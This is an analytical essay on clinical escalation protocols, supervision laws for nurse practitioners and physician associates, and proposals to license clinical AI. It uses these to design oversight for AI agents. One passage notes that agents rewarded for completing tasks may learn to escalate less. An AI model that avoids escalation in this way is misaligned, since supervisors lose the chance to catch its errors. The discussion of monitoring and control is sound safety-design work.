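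Leng's attempt to count cases involving PAs shows why counting is difficult. Coroners write a special report when they think a death reveals a risk of future deaths. Among hospital staff, coroners named more PAs in these reports than one would expect from the size of the profession, yet PAs were involved in fewer never events than expected. Coroners may have been quicker to mention a PA once PAs were controversial, or the two sources may cover different mistakes. In primary care, only one coroner's report mentioned a PA, fewer than expected. But with a single report, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average runs from 0.03 to 5.6 reports over the same period.

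Cases can also mislead about causes. Suppose an inquiry examines ten deaths and finds that in nine of them the PA never called a doctor. If PAs also make no call in nine out of ten ordinary consultations, the deaths were typical in that respect. To learn whether calling would have helped, the inquiry would need to compare the patients who died with similar patients who survived. Leng recommended that safety systems routinely record which staff group was involved in an incident, which would help with counting incidents but would not provide that comparison.

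### Cases that look routine

As far as the coroners and the family could tell, the PAs who treated Chesterton and Marking didn't call for help because they didn't realise that anything was seriously wrong, not because they considered calling and decided against it. The RCP similarly told Leng, in evidence quoted in the Bindmans filing, that PAs who do not understand their own limits may be unable to escalate appropriately.

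An AI agent that asks for help only when it is unsure will have the same weakness. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and makes a serious mistake in 100 of them. It flags 1,000 cases as doubtful, including 70 of the mistakes, and its supervisor corrects all 70. The other 30 are among the 9,000 cases the agent treated as routine, which the supervisor has no particular reason to check. Lowering the agent's threshold for asking would catch some of them but interrupt the supervisor more often, and it would still miss mistakes the agent makes with full confidence. The policy would also look better than it is, because every case the supervisor saw ended well.

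The remedy is to add triggers for review. A rule that a doctor must see any patient who returns with the same problem would have required a GP to see Chesterton at the second visit, however confident the PA was. After another patient, Ben Peters, died, a coroner criticised the hospital for having no policy on when patients could leave one of its units without a medical review. Hospital warning scores work the same way, requiring staff to call for help once a patient's vital signs are abnormal enough. For an AI agent that handles billing complaints, the equivalent might be to send a customer's second complaint about the same charge to a person.

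Such rules catch only the problems someone foresaw, and a rule about second visits does not help a patient who dies after the first. They also work only if the supervisor has time to examine the case. If the practice had sent Chesterton's second visit to the GP as one of hundreds of items to sign, the result would probably have been the same.

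## Escalation protocols and how often they are followed

A trigger protects a patient only if someone notices that the patient meets the condition and then calls for help. Hospitals have worked on both steps for decades, because patients who have a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward have often shown warning signs beforehand. Yet staff who notice the signs do not reliably call, even where the rules are clear and help is available by phone.

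### Scoring vital signs

The fictional clinic's trigger used one measurement, blood oxygen below 92 percent. British hospitals combine several in the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2. Staff measure six vital signs and score each from 0 to 3, with higher scores for readings further from normal. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The bands below come from the Royal College of Physicians' chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

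Suppose the 67-year-old woman with pneumonia is now on a hospital ward.

| Measurement | Her reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Blood oxygen | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.6°C | 38.1–39.0°C | 1 |
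| Total | | | 6 |

None of these readings is alarming alone, and her oxygen would not have set off the clinic's trigger. But her total is 6, and a companion chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), requires an urgent assessment at that score. If an hour later she is breathing 25 times a minute and nothing else has changed, her breathing scores 3 instead of 2, and the new total of 7 requires an emergency team.

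| Score | Minimum monitoring | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Nobody; routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 on any one measurement | Hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | Hourly | A clinician or team skilled in acute illness, urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills, as an emergency |

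The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) adds that a clinician's concern should always override the score if the clinician thinks escalation is necessary, so a nurse who is worried about a patient with a score of 1 can still call. The report also tells staff to treat confusion as new, which scores 3 points, until they have confirmed that it isn't, so they err towards calling when they are unsure.

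The second version also has a separate oxygen scale for patients with a particular kind of chronic respiratory failure, whose normal oxygen level is low. On this scale, 90 percent scores 0 instead of 3. A competent clinician has to decide to use it and record the decision. The scale prevents some needless calls, but *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) still lists the reliance on "normal" readings among the score's limitations.

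### Missed calls and needless ones

Any threshold involves a trade-off between missing patients who need help and calling staff to patients who don't. The college wanted to avoid a trigger so sensitive that constant alerts would overwhelm the response teams, or so insensitive that the teams were never called.

In the original score, a single extreme reading, worth 3 points, counted the same as a total of 5. Researchers then found in a large set of patient data that escalating on any single 3, as well as on totals of 5 or more, would increase the workload by 40 percent but detect only 3 percent more adverse outcomes. Suppose the total alone produces 1,000 calls, 100 of them for patients who will deteriorate. If both percentages are relative increases, the additional rule produces 400 more calls and finds 3 more patients, which is about one useful call in 133, compared with one in 10 for the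 total alone. The college kept a ward doctor's review for a single 3 but stopped treating it as equal to a total of 5.

A sensitive score can also produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. In one study that the college cites, a score of 3 or more on arrival at an emergency department flagged 93 percent of the patients at risk of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and wrongly flagged 23 percent of the others (a specificity of 77 percent). If 20 of 1,000 arrivals are at risk, the score flags about 19 of them and about 225 of the other 980, so about one alert in 13 is correct. If 100 are at risk, nearly one in three is correct.

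The same alert threshold can be sensible in one department and a nuisance in another. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed problem is compared with a false alert, and on whether people will keep responding once they have learned that most alerts are false.

### Events that require a call

Hospitals can instead list events that a trainee must always report to the attending physician. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American residency programmes, requires each programme to have such guidelines. Typical examples of these events are transfers to intensive care and end-of-life decisions. The Pennsylvania intensive care unit's rule about discussing every new admission within an hour worked in much the same way.

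A list of events to report requires no arithmetic and little judgement, since everyone can see whether a patient has moved to intensive care. It also makes failures easy to audit. In 2011 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues reported the results of giving surgical residents at four Harvard teaching hospitals such a list on a card. Before the cards, the residents had not told an attending about 26 of 80 critical events (33 percent). Afterwards they failed to report 1 of 47 (2 percent). The change is too large to be chance, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the residents may have known that someone was checking.

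Escalation under these lists can come too late. By the time a patient needs intensive care, the best moment for the attending's advice may have passed. A list for an AI agent works better when it names actions the agent is about to take, such as closing an account or sending a large payment, because the supervisor can still stop them.

### Triage by telephone

In telephone triage, a nurse talks to a patient who wants to see a doctor and decides whether the patient needs one. In the BMJ in 1998, Val Lattimer and colleagues reported a year-long trial at an English GP cooperative that took calls in the evenings and at weekends. During randomly chosen periods, experienced nurses with decision-support software answered first. They handled 49.8 percent of calls without passing them to a GP. GPs gave 69 percent less telephone advice and made 23 percent fewer home visits. Deaths within a week and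 emergency hospital admissions were no more common.

The result in daytime general practice was less impressive. The ESTEEM trial, which John Campbell and colleagues published in the Lancet in 2014, randomly assigned 42 British practices to triage by a GP, triage by a nurse using software, or usual care. It followed 20,990 patients who had asked for a same-day GP appointment. Over the next 28 days, patients averaged 1.91 contacts with the practice or other health services under usual care, 2.65 with GP triage and 2.81 with nurse triage. Costs were about the same in all three groups.

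Nurse triage therefore added 0.9 contacts per patient. The triage call is itself one contact, so it replaced only about a tenth of another contact on average. Triage also moved work from GPs to nurses and from the surgery to the phone, which may be worth doing where GPs are scarce.

The two trials are compatible, because Lattimer's team mainly counted work that GPs no longer had to do that night, while Campbell's counted everything for four weeks. A company that judges an AI agent by the share of customers it handles without human help is using something like Lattimer's measure. The agent could handle half of all enquiries this way and still create work if many of those customers contact the company again the following week.

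### The MERIT trial

Scores and lists are useful only if calling for help helps the patient. The largest test of this was the MERIT trial in Australia, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005). A medical emergency team is a group of staff with critical care skills who come to a ward before a patient's heart stops. In MERIT, the team had at least one doctor and one nurse from the emergency department or intensive care unit.

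The investigators studied 23 hospitals without such a team and randomly assigned 12 to introduce one. The other 11 kept their usual cardiac arrest teams and received no training about the new system. After two months of baseline measurement, staff at the 12 hospitals had four months of training, and the teams then operated for six.

Staff were to call if a patient's airway was in danger, if breathing fell below 5 or rose above 36 breaths a minute, if the pulse fell below 40 or rose above 140, or if systolic blood pressure fell below 90. They were also to call if a patient had a sharp drop in consciousness or repeated seizures, or if they were seriously worried about a patient who met none of the other criteria.

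| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the team | Hospitals with the team | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Any of the three outcomes below | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

Calls nearly tripled, but no outcome improved by more than chance could explain. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths did fall during the trial, but that was across both groups of hospitals combined.

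In the hospitals with a team, staff called it for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. In the other hospitals, staff called an emergency team for 9 percent of such patients. The Hospitalist's *The Questionable Benefit of Medical Emergency Teams* reports that staff in both groups called about equally often when patients met the criteria before an arrest or unexpected death. Many of the additional calls were therefore for other patients. More than 80 percent of calls in the hospitals with a team had no connection with an arrest or death. Some of those calls were presumably needless and others may have prevented an arrest, but we can't tell which from the trial.

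Teams were called for so few of the right patients that even an excellent team would have struggled to reduce the total number of bad outcomes. If a timely call prevents a quarter of bad outcomes, raising the share of patients who get one from 9 to 30 percent would reduce bad outcomes by about 5 percent. MERIT had no realistic chance of detecting a change that small, because the rate of the combined outcome varied so much between hospitals. At baseline, it ranged from 0.58 to 19.83 per 1,000 admissions among the 12 hospitals that were to get a team. The combined outcome also counted a transfer to intensive care as a failure, even though a team that does its job will sometimes send a patient there.

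Two later analyses of the same data are more favourable to the teams, but neither is convincing. Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, found that hospitals with a team improved more if they had started with more adverse events. For every 10 additional events per 1,000 admissions at baseline, the rate later fell by about 6 more. But a hospital whose two-month baseline was high by chance will usually record fewer events afterwards, with or without a team. Cardiac arrests showed the same pattern in the hospitals without a team. A conventional comparison of hospitals with high and low baselines also found no significant benefit in the high group.

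*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009) used 3,700 calls from the trial. When the share of calls that were "early" was 10 percentage points higher, there were 2 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions. But the paper defined an "early" call as one not associated with an arrest or death, so a hospital with fewer arrests will tend to have a higher share of early calls for that reason alone.

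MERIT is therefore weak evidence against emergency teams. It is much better evidence that most patients who need the team may not get it in time, even when a hospital has written clear criteria, trained its staff for four months, and provided a team around the clock.

### Why staff do not call

A 2012 study by Bill Shearer and colleagues examined failures to escalate at four Melbourne hospitals. About 4 percent of adult inpatients were physiologically unstable at the time of the survey, and 42 percent of those had not received the response that the protocol required. In most of these cases, staff had recognised that the patient met the criteria (69 percent) and had been "quite" or "very" concerned (76 percent). Interviews with 91 staff suggested that the reasons for not escalating were mainly social and cultural.

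Fear of reproach is one reason staff don't follow escalation protocols. A junior nurse who calls the emergency team may be bypassing the ward's own doctor, and if the patient turns out to be fine, the nurse has annoyed both the doctor and the team. Many staff prefer to try the ward doctor first, even when this breaks the protocol. Staff can also get used to warning signs. On a ward where half the patients breathe fast, 25 breaths a minute doesn't look like an emergency, particularly if the last three calls were false alarms. And a nurse with eight patients may put off a call that will take half an hour.

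These failures are common enough that the American Heart Association's form for recording emergency team calls has a box for triggers present "but team not immediately activated". Culture isn't the whole explanation, since the form's reasons for delay also include staff who did not know or misunderstood the criteria, phones or pagers that did not work, and callers who gave incomplete information.

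Clinicians aren't always reluctant to ask for help. The NPs in Chan and Chen's study requested more consults than physicians did, although no rule required them to. Asking a specialist for an opinion is probably much easier than summoning an emergency team, because it reflects less on the person who asks.

### Structured messages

A call can also fail because the listener doesn't grasp how serious the problem is. Many hospitals teach staff to use SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning about the woman with pneumonia would report that her score has risen from 3 to 6 (situation), that she came in yesterday and is taking antibiotics (background), that she seems to be getting worse despite them (assessment), and that the doctor should see her within half an hour (recommendation). The recommendation probably matters most, because it gives a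 junior person a standard way to tell a senior one what to do.

Some evidence suggests that SBAR saves lives. Koen De Meester and colleagues trained nurses on 16 wards of a Belgian hospital to use it, and reported in 2013 that unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions while unplanned admissions to intensive care rose, as one would expect if doctors were responding earlier. But the study covered only about 37,000 admissions, so the rates imply perhaps two dozen unexpected deaths in total. It also had no comparison group. Unexpected deaths fell in MERIT too when hospitals with and without the team were counted together, so a fall after an intervention is not good evidence that the intervention caused it.

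An AI agent can easily produce a message in this format every time. Getting the assessment right is harder, and a neat summary of a misunderstood case may be more persuasive than a muddled one.

### Escalation by patients and families

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021. An inquest found that a change in her care plan could have prevented her death, according to BBC News' *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success*. Her mother began campaigning for families to be able to bypass staff who weren't listening. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can phone for an urgent review by a critical care outreach team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Hospitals must also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

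People made more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The most recent detailed outcomes, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), cover the first 13,481 calls.

| Caller | Calls | Related to acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
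| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. The remaining 1,832 led only to advice. Most of the calls that weren't about deterioration were about poor communication or another clinical problem, such as a delayed test or a medication.

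Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern a patient who was deteriorating, but family calls identified more than twice as many of these patients. A hospital that judged callers only by their hit rate would have closed the line to families, even though their calls were more useful. Staff made nearly 2,000 calls, which suggests that their concerns were also going unanswered, since the line exists for people in that situation.

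Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 1,816 of these (81 percent), the score would not have triggered escalation, yet 1,248 of those 1,816 calls (69 percent) led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Families and staff were evidently noticing things that did not show in the vital signs, or not yet.

These figures mostly leave out the score's successes, because nobody needs to phone the Martha's Rule line if the score rises and a doctor comes promptly. They therefore don't show that the score misses 81 percent of deteriorating patients. They also can't show how many treatments would have changed anyway a few hours later, and NHS England warns against using them to compare escalation tools. A three-year national evaluation began in July 2026.

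The other 439 calls are also troubling, because the score should already have triggered escalation but someone still felt the need to phone. Of these calls, 360 (82 percent) led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Perhaps staff had escalated some of the cases and were waiting for a response, but in others the protocol had presumably failed, much as it did in MERIT.

Such a line has not overwhelmed hospitals so far. The 1,180 calls in March 2026 amount to fewer than one per 1,000 admissions, based on about 1.5 million admissions a month. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no additional clinical staff. The NHS plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments by March 2028. The volume may grow, though, because only about one person in three knows that the process exists, according to The Independent's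 *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026).

### When an AI agent has to make the call

Some of the reasons staff don't call should not apply to an AI agent. An agent has no career to protect and no colleagues to be embarrassed in front of. It doesn't get tired, and it can check every case against every rule. Better still, the operator can have ordinary software check the triggers, so that the call goes out whatever the agent concludes. In MERIT, a nurse had to notice that a patient met the criteria and then decide to call. With an agent, the call can be automatic, and on the evidence above this is probably the largest single advantage an agent has over ward staff.

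Developers could accidentally make AI agents as reluctant to escalate as people are. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks, or users rate it poorly whenever it stops to ask, it may learn to ask less often, much as a nurse does after being told off for asking. Operators who want agents to escalate should at least avoid penalizing them for it.

An escalation trigger works only on what someone has measured. If the agent records those facts, one misunderstanding can cause a wrong decision and also prevent the alarm. Triggers should therefore use data from another source where possible, such as the amount in the payment system instead of the amount in the agent's summary.

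Human supervisors will still get used to false alarms and start to dismiss them, and an agent that handles thousands of cases a day can produce false alarms far faster than a ward can. At the sepsis score's 77 percent specificity, an agent with 10,000 routine cases a day would send its supervisors about 2,300 false alarms. An alert threshold that is tolerable for one nurse's patients may be useless at that scale.

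Someone other than the agent should also be able to escalate, because the agent and its triggers can miss serious problems. If they miss 30 of every 100, and the people affected notice and report 40 percent of those, the number nobody catches falls from 30 to 18. The gain depends on these people noticing things the agent doesn't, as families do when they know what the patient is normally like. It will be smaller if customers know only what the agent has told them.

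The customer's route to a person also has to bypass the agent. A call under Martha's Rule goes to a different team from the one treating the patient. If the agent that made a decision also judges whether a complaint about it deserves a person's attention, the customer is in roughly the position of a family who can only ask the same doctor again. Employees who work alongside the agent should have the same route, since the NHS figures suggest that they will use it less often than outsiders but be right more often when they do. An operator can also copy the practice of asking patients a daily question. Of the calls about deterioration prompted by patients' answers, 80 percent led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Asking customers a few days later whether their problem is solved takes little effort, and some will report a failure that they would never have phoned about.

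## Delegation rules and proposals to apply them to AI

US state law determines whether an NP must have a physician to consult. AANP's *State Practice Environment* (2026) sorts the states into three groups, and Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists the states in each.

| Regime | What the law requires | Where, in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full practice | NPs diagnose, treat and prescribe under the authority of the state nursing board alone | 27 states and Washington, D.C. | Massachusetts |
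| Reduced practice | A career-long collaborative agreement with another health provider, or limits on where the NP may do some of the work | 12 states | Arkansas |
| Restricted practice | Career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider | 11 states | Missouri |

The labels "full", "reduced" and "restricted" practice come from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP), which favours full practice, and each covers a range of rules. Massachusetts is a full-practice state, but new NPs there must work under a practice agreement for a set period. Missouri's statute uses the term "collaborating" physician, which suggests reduced practice, but AANP classes the state as restricted.

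*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) examines the delegation rules in Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida as a possible model for regulating medical AI. It reports that in Arkansas the practice had to keep the written agreement on site and show it to the nursing board on request. If there were complaints, the state medical board could examine whether the physician or the nurse practitioner was failing to manage their responsibilities.

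### A practice agreement in Missouri

Missouri's law is unusually specific about what an agreement must contain. *House Bill No. 3217*, a 2026 proposal in the Missouri House of Representatives to amend the law, reprints the existing text.

| Element | Missouri's rule for NPs |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Treatment within the NP's scope of practice that fits the skill and training of both the NP and the physician |
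| Drugs | Most drugs, but only some controlled ones; at most five days' supply of hydrocodone (an opioid) and certain other narcotics, without refills |
| Chart review | At least 10 percent of charts every 14 days, and 20 percent of those in which the NP prescribes controlled drugs |
| Physician's availability | Geographically close or linked by telehealth; present at least every two weeks if the NP diagnoses patients and starts treatment; cover for absences |
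| Number supervised | At most six full-time NPs, PAs or similar clinicians per physician, not counting hospital staff who treat inpatients |
| Experience | One month with the physician continuously present |

The agreement must also provide for a notice telling patients that they may see an NP and that they have the right to see the physician. Chesterton's family in England would have benefited from such a notice. Physicians must report any change to their agreements to the state within 30 days, which should help keep the paperwork from going out of date as it did at Loma Linda.

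None of the eleven provisions that the statute requires is a list of triggers for telling the physician about a patient. An NP and a physician can add one, but the statute itself deals more with distances and percentages.

An NP who sees 80 patients a week produces 160 charts every two weeks, and the supervising physician must read 16 of them, which is manageable. With six such NPs, the physician must read 96 charts, which takes eight hours at five minutes each. The bill would raise the cap from six clinicians to ten, and a physician supervising ten such NPs would spend more than 13 hours reading charts.

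### Evidence and compromise

Some elements of these agreements have decent support. The trials of nurse-led care and Cooper's review of PAs both favour giving mid-level clinicians defined work with patients whose problem is known. It also makes sense to require the supervising physician to be able to do the work. *Legal Requirements for Physicians Supervising Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, guidance from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), advises a geriatrician not to supervise someone who will mainly treat children.

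The rules on availability fit the evidence less well. In the Pennsylvania intensive care trial, a specialist on the phone did about as well as one in the building, so Missouri is probably right to accept telehealth in place of proximity. But residents in that unit had to discuss every new admission, and Missouri's statute does not require this. Required contact also varies between states for no obvious reason. AAFP lists one state where a PA and physician must be in touch monthly and another where they must meet weekly.

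Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewing 10 percent of charts protects patients, or whether 20 percent would do so better. Reading more of the charts that involve controlled drugs is sensible, because those drugs can do serious harm. Still, Chan and Chen found that NPs prescribed opioids to fewer patients than physicians did, so drug limits may not address the weakest part of NPs' work. (State limits on such prescriptions may explain some of that difference.)

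The caps look like compromises. Texas allows seven clinicians per physician and Missouri allows six, according to AANP. The Texas Administrative Code lifts the cap for practices that serve medically underserved patients and for some hospital practices. If a physician could not safely supervise an eighth NP in Dallas, an eighth would probably be unsafe in a poor rural county too. The exemption may still be wise because patients there might otherwise get no care, but that is an argument about access, not safety. Burns and colleagues' study of anaesthetists supports having some limit on a supervisor's load, but it doesn't show that the limit should be six or seven.

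The required hours of experience have the weakest basis. Eleven full-practice states make NPs keep a practice agreement for a set time before they can practice independently. AANP's *Research Snapshot* (2025) calls these rules "political compromises" and states that no evidence supports them. AANP has an interest in that conclusion, but the numbers look arbitrary. AAFP's guidance lists 2,080 hours for one state, exactly a year of 40-hour weeks, and 3,000 for another. A 2026 bill in Missouri, described in AMNP's *Legislative Update*, would allow independence after 2,000 hours. Chan and Chen found that experience made NPs faster relative to physicians but did not reduce the gap in preventable hospital stays, which is a reason to doubt that hours measure safety. A new graduate with 750 hours of clinical training probably needs close supervision for a while, but nobody has shown for how long.

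Some supervision also continues after a state repeals the legal requirement for it. In full-practice states with no hours rule, 32 percent of the NPs in AANP's surveys still had a practice agreement. Of those who gave a reason in 2024, 80 percent said their employer required it. Comparisons of states by their laws therefore understate the effect of supervision itself, much as comparisons based on the Medicare opt-out for nurse anaesthetists did.

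The federal government now favours states with looser rules when it distributes funds from a new rural health programme. It awards states points based on their category on AANP's map, according to a conference talk published by NCSBN (2026), the national council of nursing boards.

### Autonomy task by task

State law gives every NP with the same licence much the same authority, although NPs differ far more from one another than the average NP does from the average physician. Medical educators distinguish more finely between doctors in training. In 2005 the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors decide how far to trust each trainee with particular pieces of work, such as admitting a patient with pneumonia or handing patients over to the night team. He called these entrustable professional activities. For each activity, the supervisor places the trainee on one of five levels.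 The last column below gives a rough equivalent for an AI agent that handles refunds.

| Level | The trainee | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches but does not act | Drafts decisions that nobody uses |
| 2 | Acts under direct supervision | Issues a refund only after a person approves it |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor quickly available | Issues refunds, with a person on call who checks them soon afterwards |
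| 4 | Acts without supervision | Issues refunds alone, with occasional audits |
| 5 | Supervises others | Checks refunds that other agents issue |

A trainee can be at level 4 for pneumonia and level 2 for inserting a chest drain. Setting levels by task suits AI agents because their reliability varies widely from task to task. An operator could start an agent at level 1 on every task and promote it on one task at a time, when its record on that task justifies it.

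The method depends on defining each activity broadly enough to include deciding whether the procedure is a good idea and noticing when it goes wrong. This was the coroner's concern in Susan Pollitt's case. Supervisors' judgements of trainees are partly subjective, and there is little evidence on whether patients do better under this method. From level 3 upwards, the method relies on trainees to recognise their own limits, which may be what an AI agent does worst.

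*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* proposes a similar scale for dental software. It treats level 3 as the critical step because at that level the software starts to carry out delegated decisions instead of only advising. But it grades whole systems. If a system reads X-rays well but plans treatment badly, a single grade would mislead a dentist about at least one of those tasks.

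### Three levels of oversight for medical AI

Morrell and colleagues want physicians to supervise autonomous medical AI because they doubt that device regulation alone is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, estimates that people report only 0.5 percent of device incidents. The users of an autonomous product are patients, who often cannot tell whether its diagnosis was right. Reports also arrive after the harm. A physician could notice problems sooner and stop some of them.

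Under one proposal, the FDA would assign each AI product to one of three models based on the regimes for nurse practitioners. It would consider the product's rating under an international system for medical software, which depends on how serious a condition the product deals with.

| Model | NP regime it follows | Physician's role | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Full practice | None | Non-serious, if nothing else calls for oversight |
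| Collaborative | Reduced practice | Writes a protocol and decides how much to review | Serious, as a minimum |
| Supervisory | Restricted practice | Reviews every diagnosis, treatment and prescription before it takes effect | Critical, always |

Weak evidence that a product works, or training data that do not resemble its patients, would justify more oversight. Hospitals and states could add restrictions but not remove them.

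The protocol in the collaborative and supervisory models is the counterpart of an NP's written agreement. It specifies which of the product's approved functions are turned on and how the physician will check them. A physician might let a product treat ordinary high blood pressure on its own but get more involved if the patient has recently had a heart attack. The physician must work at the practice, specialise in the relevant field and have training in overseeing the product. Manufacturers would have to build in ways to turn functions on or off and monitor them, and a regulator could revoke the protocol.

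Morrell and colleagues illustrate the difference between collaborative and supervisory protocols with a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, the physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child, whereas under a supervisory one the physician would review every decision before it takes effect.

Reviewing every tenth prescription finds only a fraction of the bad ones, and it misses every case in which the product wrongly sends a child home without antibiotics, because those cases produce no prescription. A physician who wants to find missed infections has to sample from all the consultations.

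The risk ratings have a related weakness, because nobody knows a patient's condition until someone diagnoses it. Most earaches are minor, but occasionally the infection has spread to the bone behind the ear. If the FDA allowed a product to treat minor ear infections independently, patients with the more serious infection would use it too. The extra hospital stays in Chan and Chen's study were mostly among patients whose cases looked simple, so the independent model may remove the physician from some of the cases where one would help most.

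Morrell and colleagues also have too much confidence in the rules they borrow, describing NP oversight as "refined and validated over several decades". Researchers have shown that NPs often do well under these arrangements, but hardly anyone has tested whether the agreements, percentages and caps are the reason. The proposal is better read as a sensible list of things to decide before deploying a product than as a proven way to supervise one.

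### Licensing a model like a clinician

Shachar returned to the subject in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, November 2025), which argues that the FDA's approach suits narrow tools. These make up most of the more than 1,000 AI products the agency has cleared. A generative model, by contrast, can work across many areas of medicine. One company may build it, another may train it further and a third may supply plug-ins, leaving nobody clearly answerable for the whole. At the time, Congress was considering a bill that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without a person's approval.

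Bressman and colleagues propose licensing clinical AI systems roughly as states license clinicians. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces the scheme. A model would take the equivalent of national board exams and then serve a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system. Its licence would cover specific functions, patients and levels of autonomy, and each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow on its wards. The model would take updated tests every year. A board could put it on probation, require fixes or suspend its licence, and would publish these decisions. Ideally, Bressman and colleagues would like a new federal board to oversee the scheme, with the FDA assessing models before release and state medical boards handling discipline.

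The local permission is probably the best part of the scheme, because a model can pass every national test and still do badly in a hospital whose patients or records differ from those in the tests. Local staff are best placed to find this out.

The accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and welcomes its flexibility, but raises three doubts. Somebody would still have to assess how a particular model might cause harm before anyone used it, so licensing could not fully replace central regulation. It is unclear who would be responsible for the model's errors. Medical boards, which know how to judge clinicians, may not be able to develop the expertise to judge AI.

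The doubt about boards' expertise seems especially serious. When a board investigates an NP, its members can ask what a competent clinician would have done and why the NP did something else. To investigate a model, they would have to reproduce the failure and work out whether it came from the model, the hospital's instructions or a plug-in. Few state boards could do that today, although a federal board with enough money probably could.

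*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applies the idea to agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The agent would first have to match or beat the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. Its licence would last one or two years and might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand serious cases to a person.

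The exam would screen out few models, since the leading ones can probably beat the median candidate easily. A human candidate's score is also more informative than a model's, because people who pass have spent years with patients and learned skills that the exam does not cover. Most of the screening would therefore have to happen during the supervised period. A clinic with no physicians would need people working remotely to review the model's work and take over serious cases. Clinical officers in Malawi's district hospitals, where doctors are scarce, already work with little supervision.

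Advocacy groups have begun writing model legislation that states could copy to license clinical AI. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) separates informational from autonomous services and ranks conditions from preventive to critical. It also states that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. Protecting those interests is a familiar accusation in the long dispute between physicians and NPs. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider. STAT News (2026) reported that states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI by May, and that Utah's medical licensing board wanted an AI prescribing pilot suspended.

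### How a model differs from a clinician

Copies of one AI model share the same blind spots, whereas NPs from the same school still make mostly different mistakes. The copies' answers vary by chance, so they won't all fail on exactly the same patients. In *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, Park and Newbold (2026) note that a limit of four patients per nurse also limits how many patients one nurse's lapse can reach. They suggest that an AI system's misjudgement could reach everyone it serves, even if the system were more reliable than any nurse. They present this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet observed it in nursing on a large scale.

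If 100 clinics each have an independent clinician with a 1 percent chance of consistently misreading a dangerous illness, one clinic on average has the problem, and more than five almost never do. If all 100 clinics instead use one AI model with the same 1 percent chance, there is a 99 percent chance that none has the problem and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The expected harm is the same, but the worst case is far worse. However, a failure in 100 clinics is easier to spot than a failure in one.

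Shared errors are a bigger problem when one agent checks another. If an agent misses 10 percent of serious problems and an independent reviewer also misses 10 percent, only 1 percent get past both. If the reviewer is another copy of the agent with the same blind spots, close to 10 percent could get past both. An operator should therefore be cautious about putting an agent at level 5, where it would supervise its own copies.

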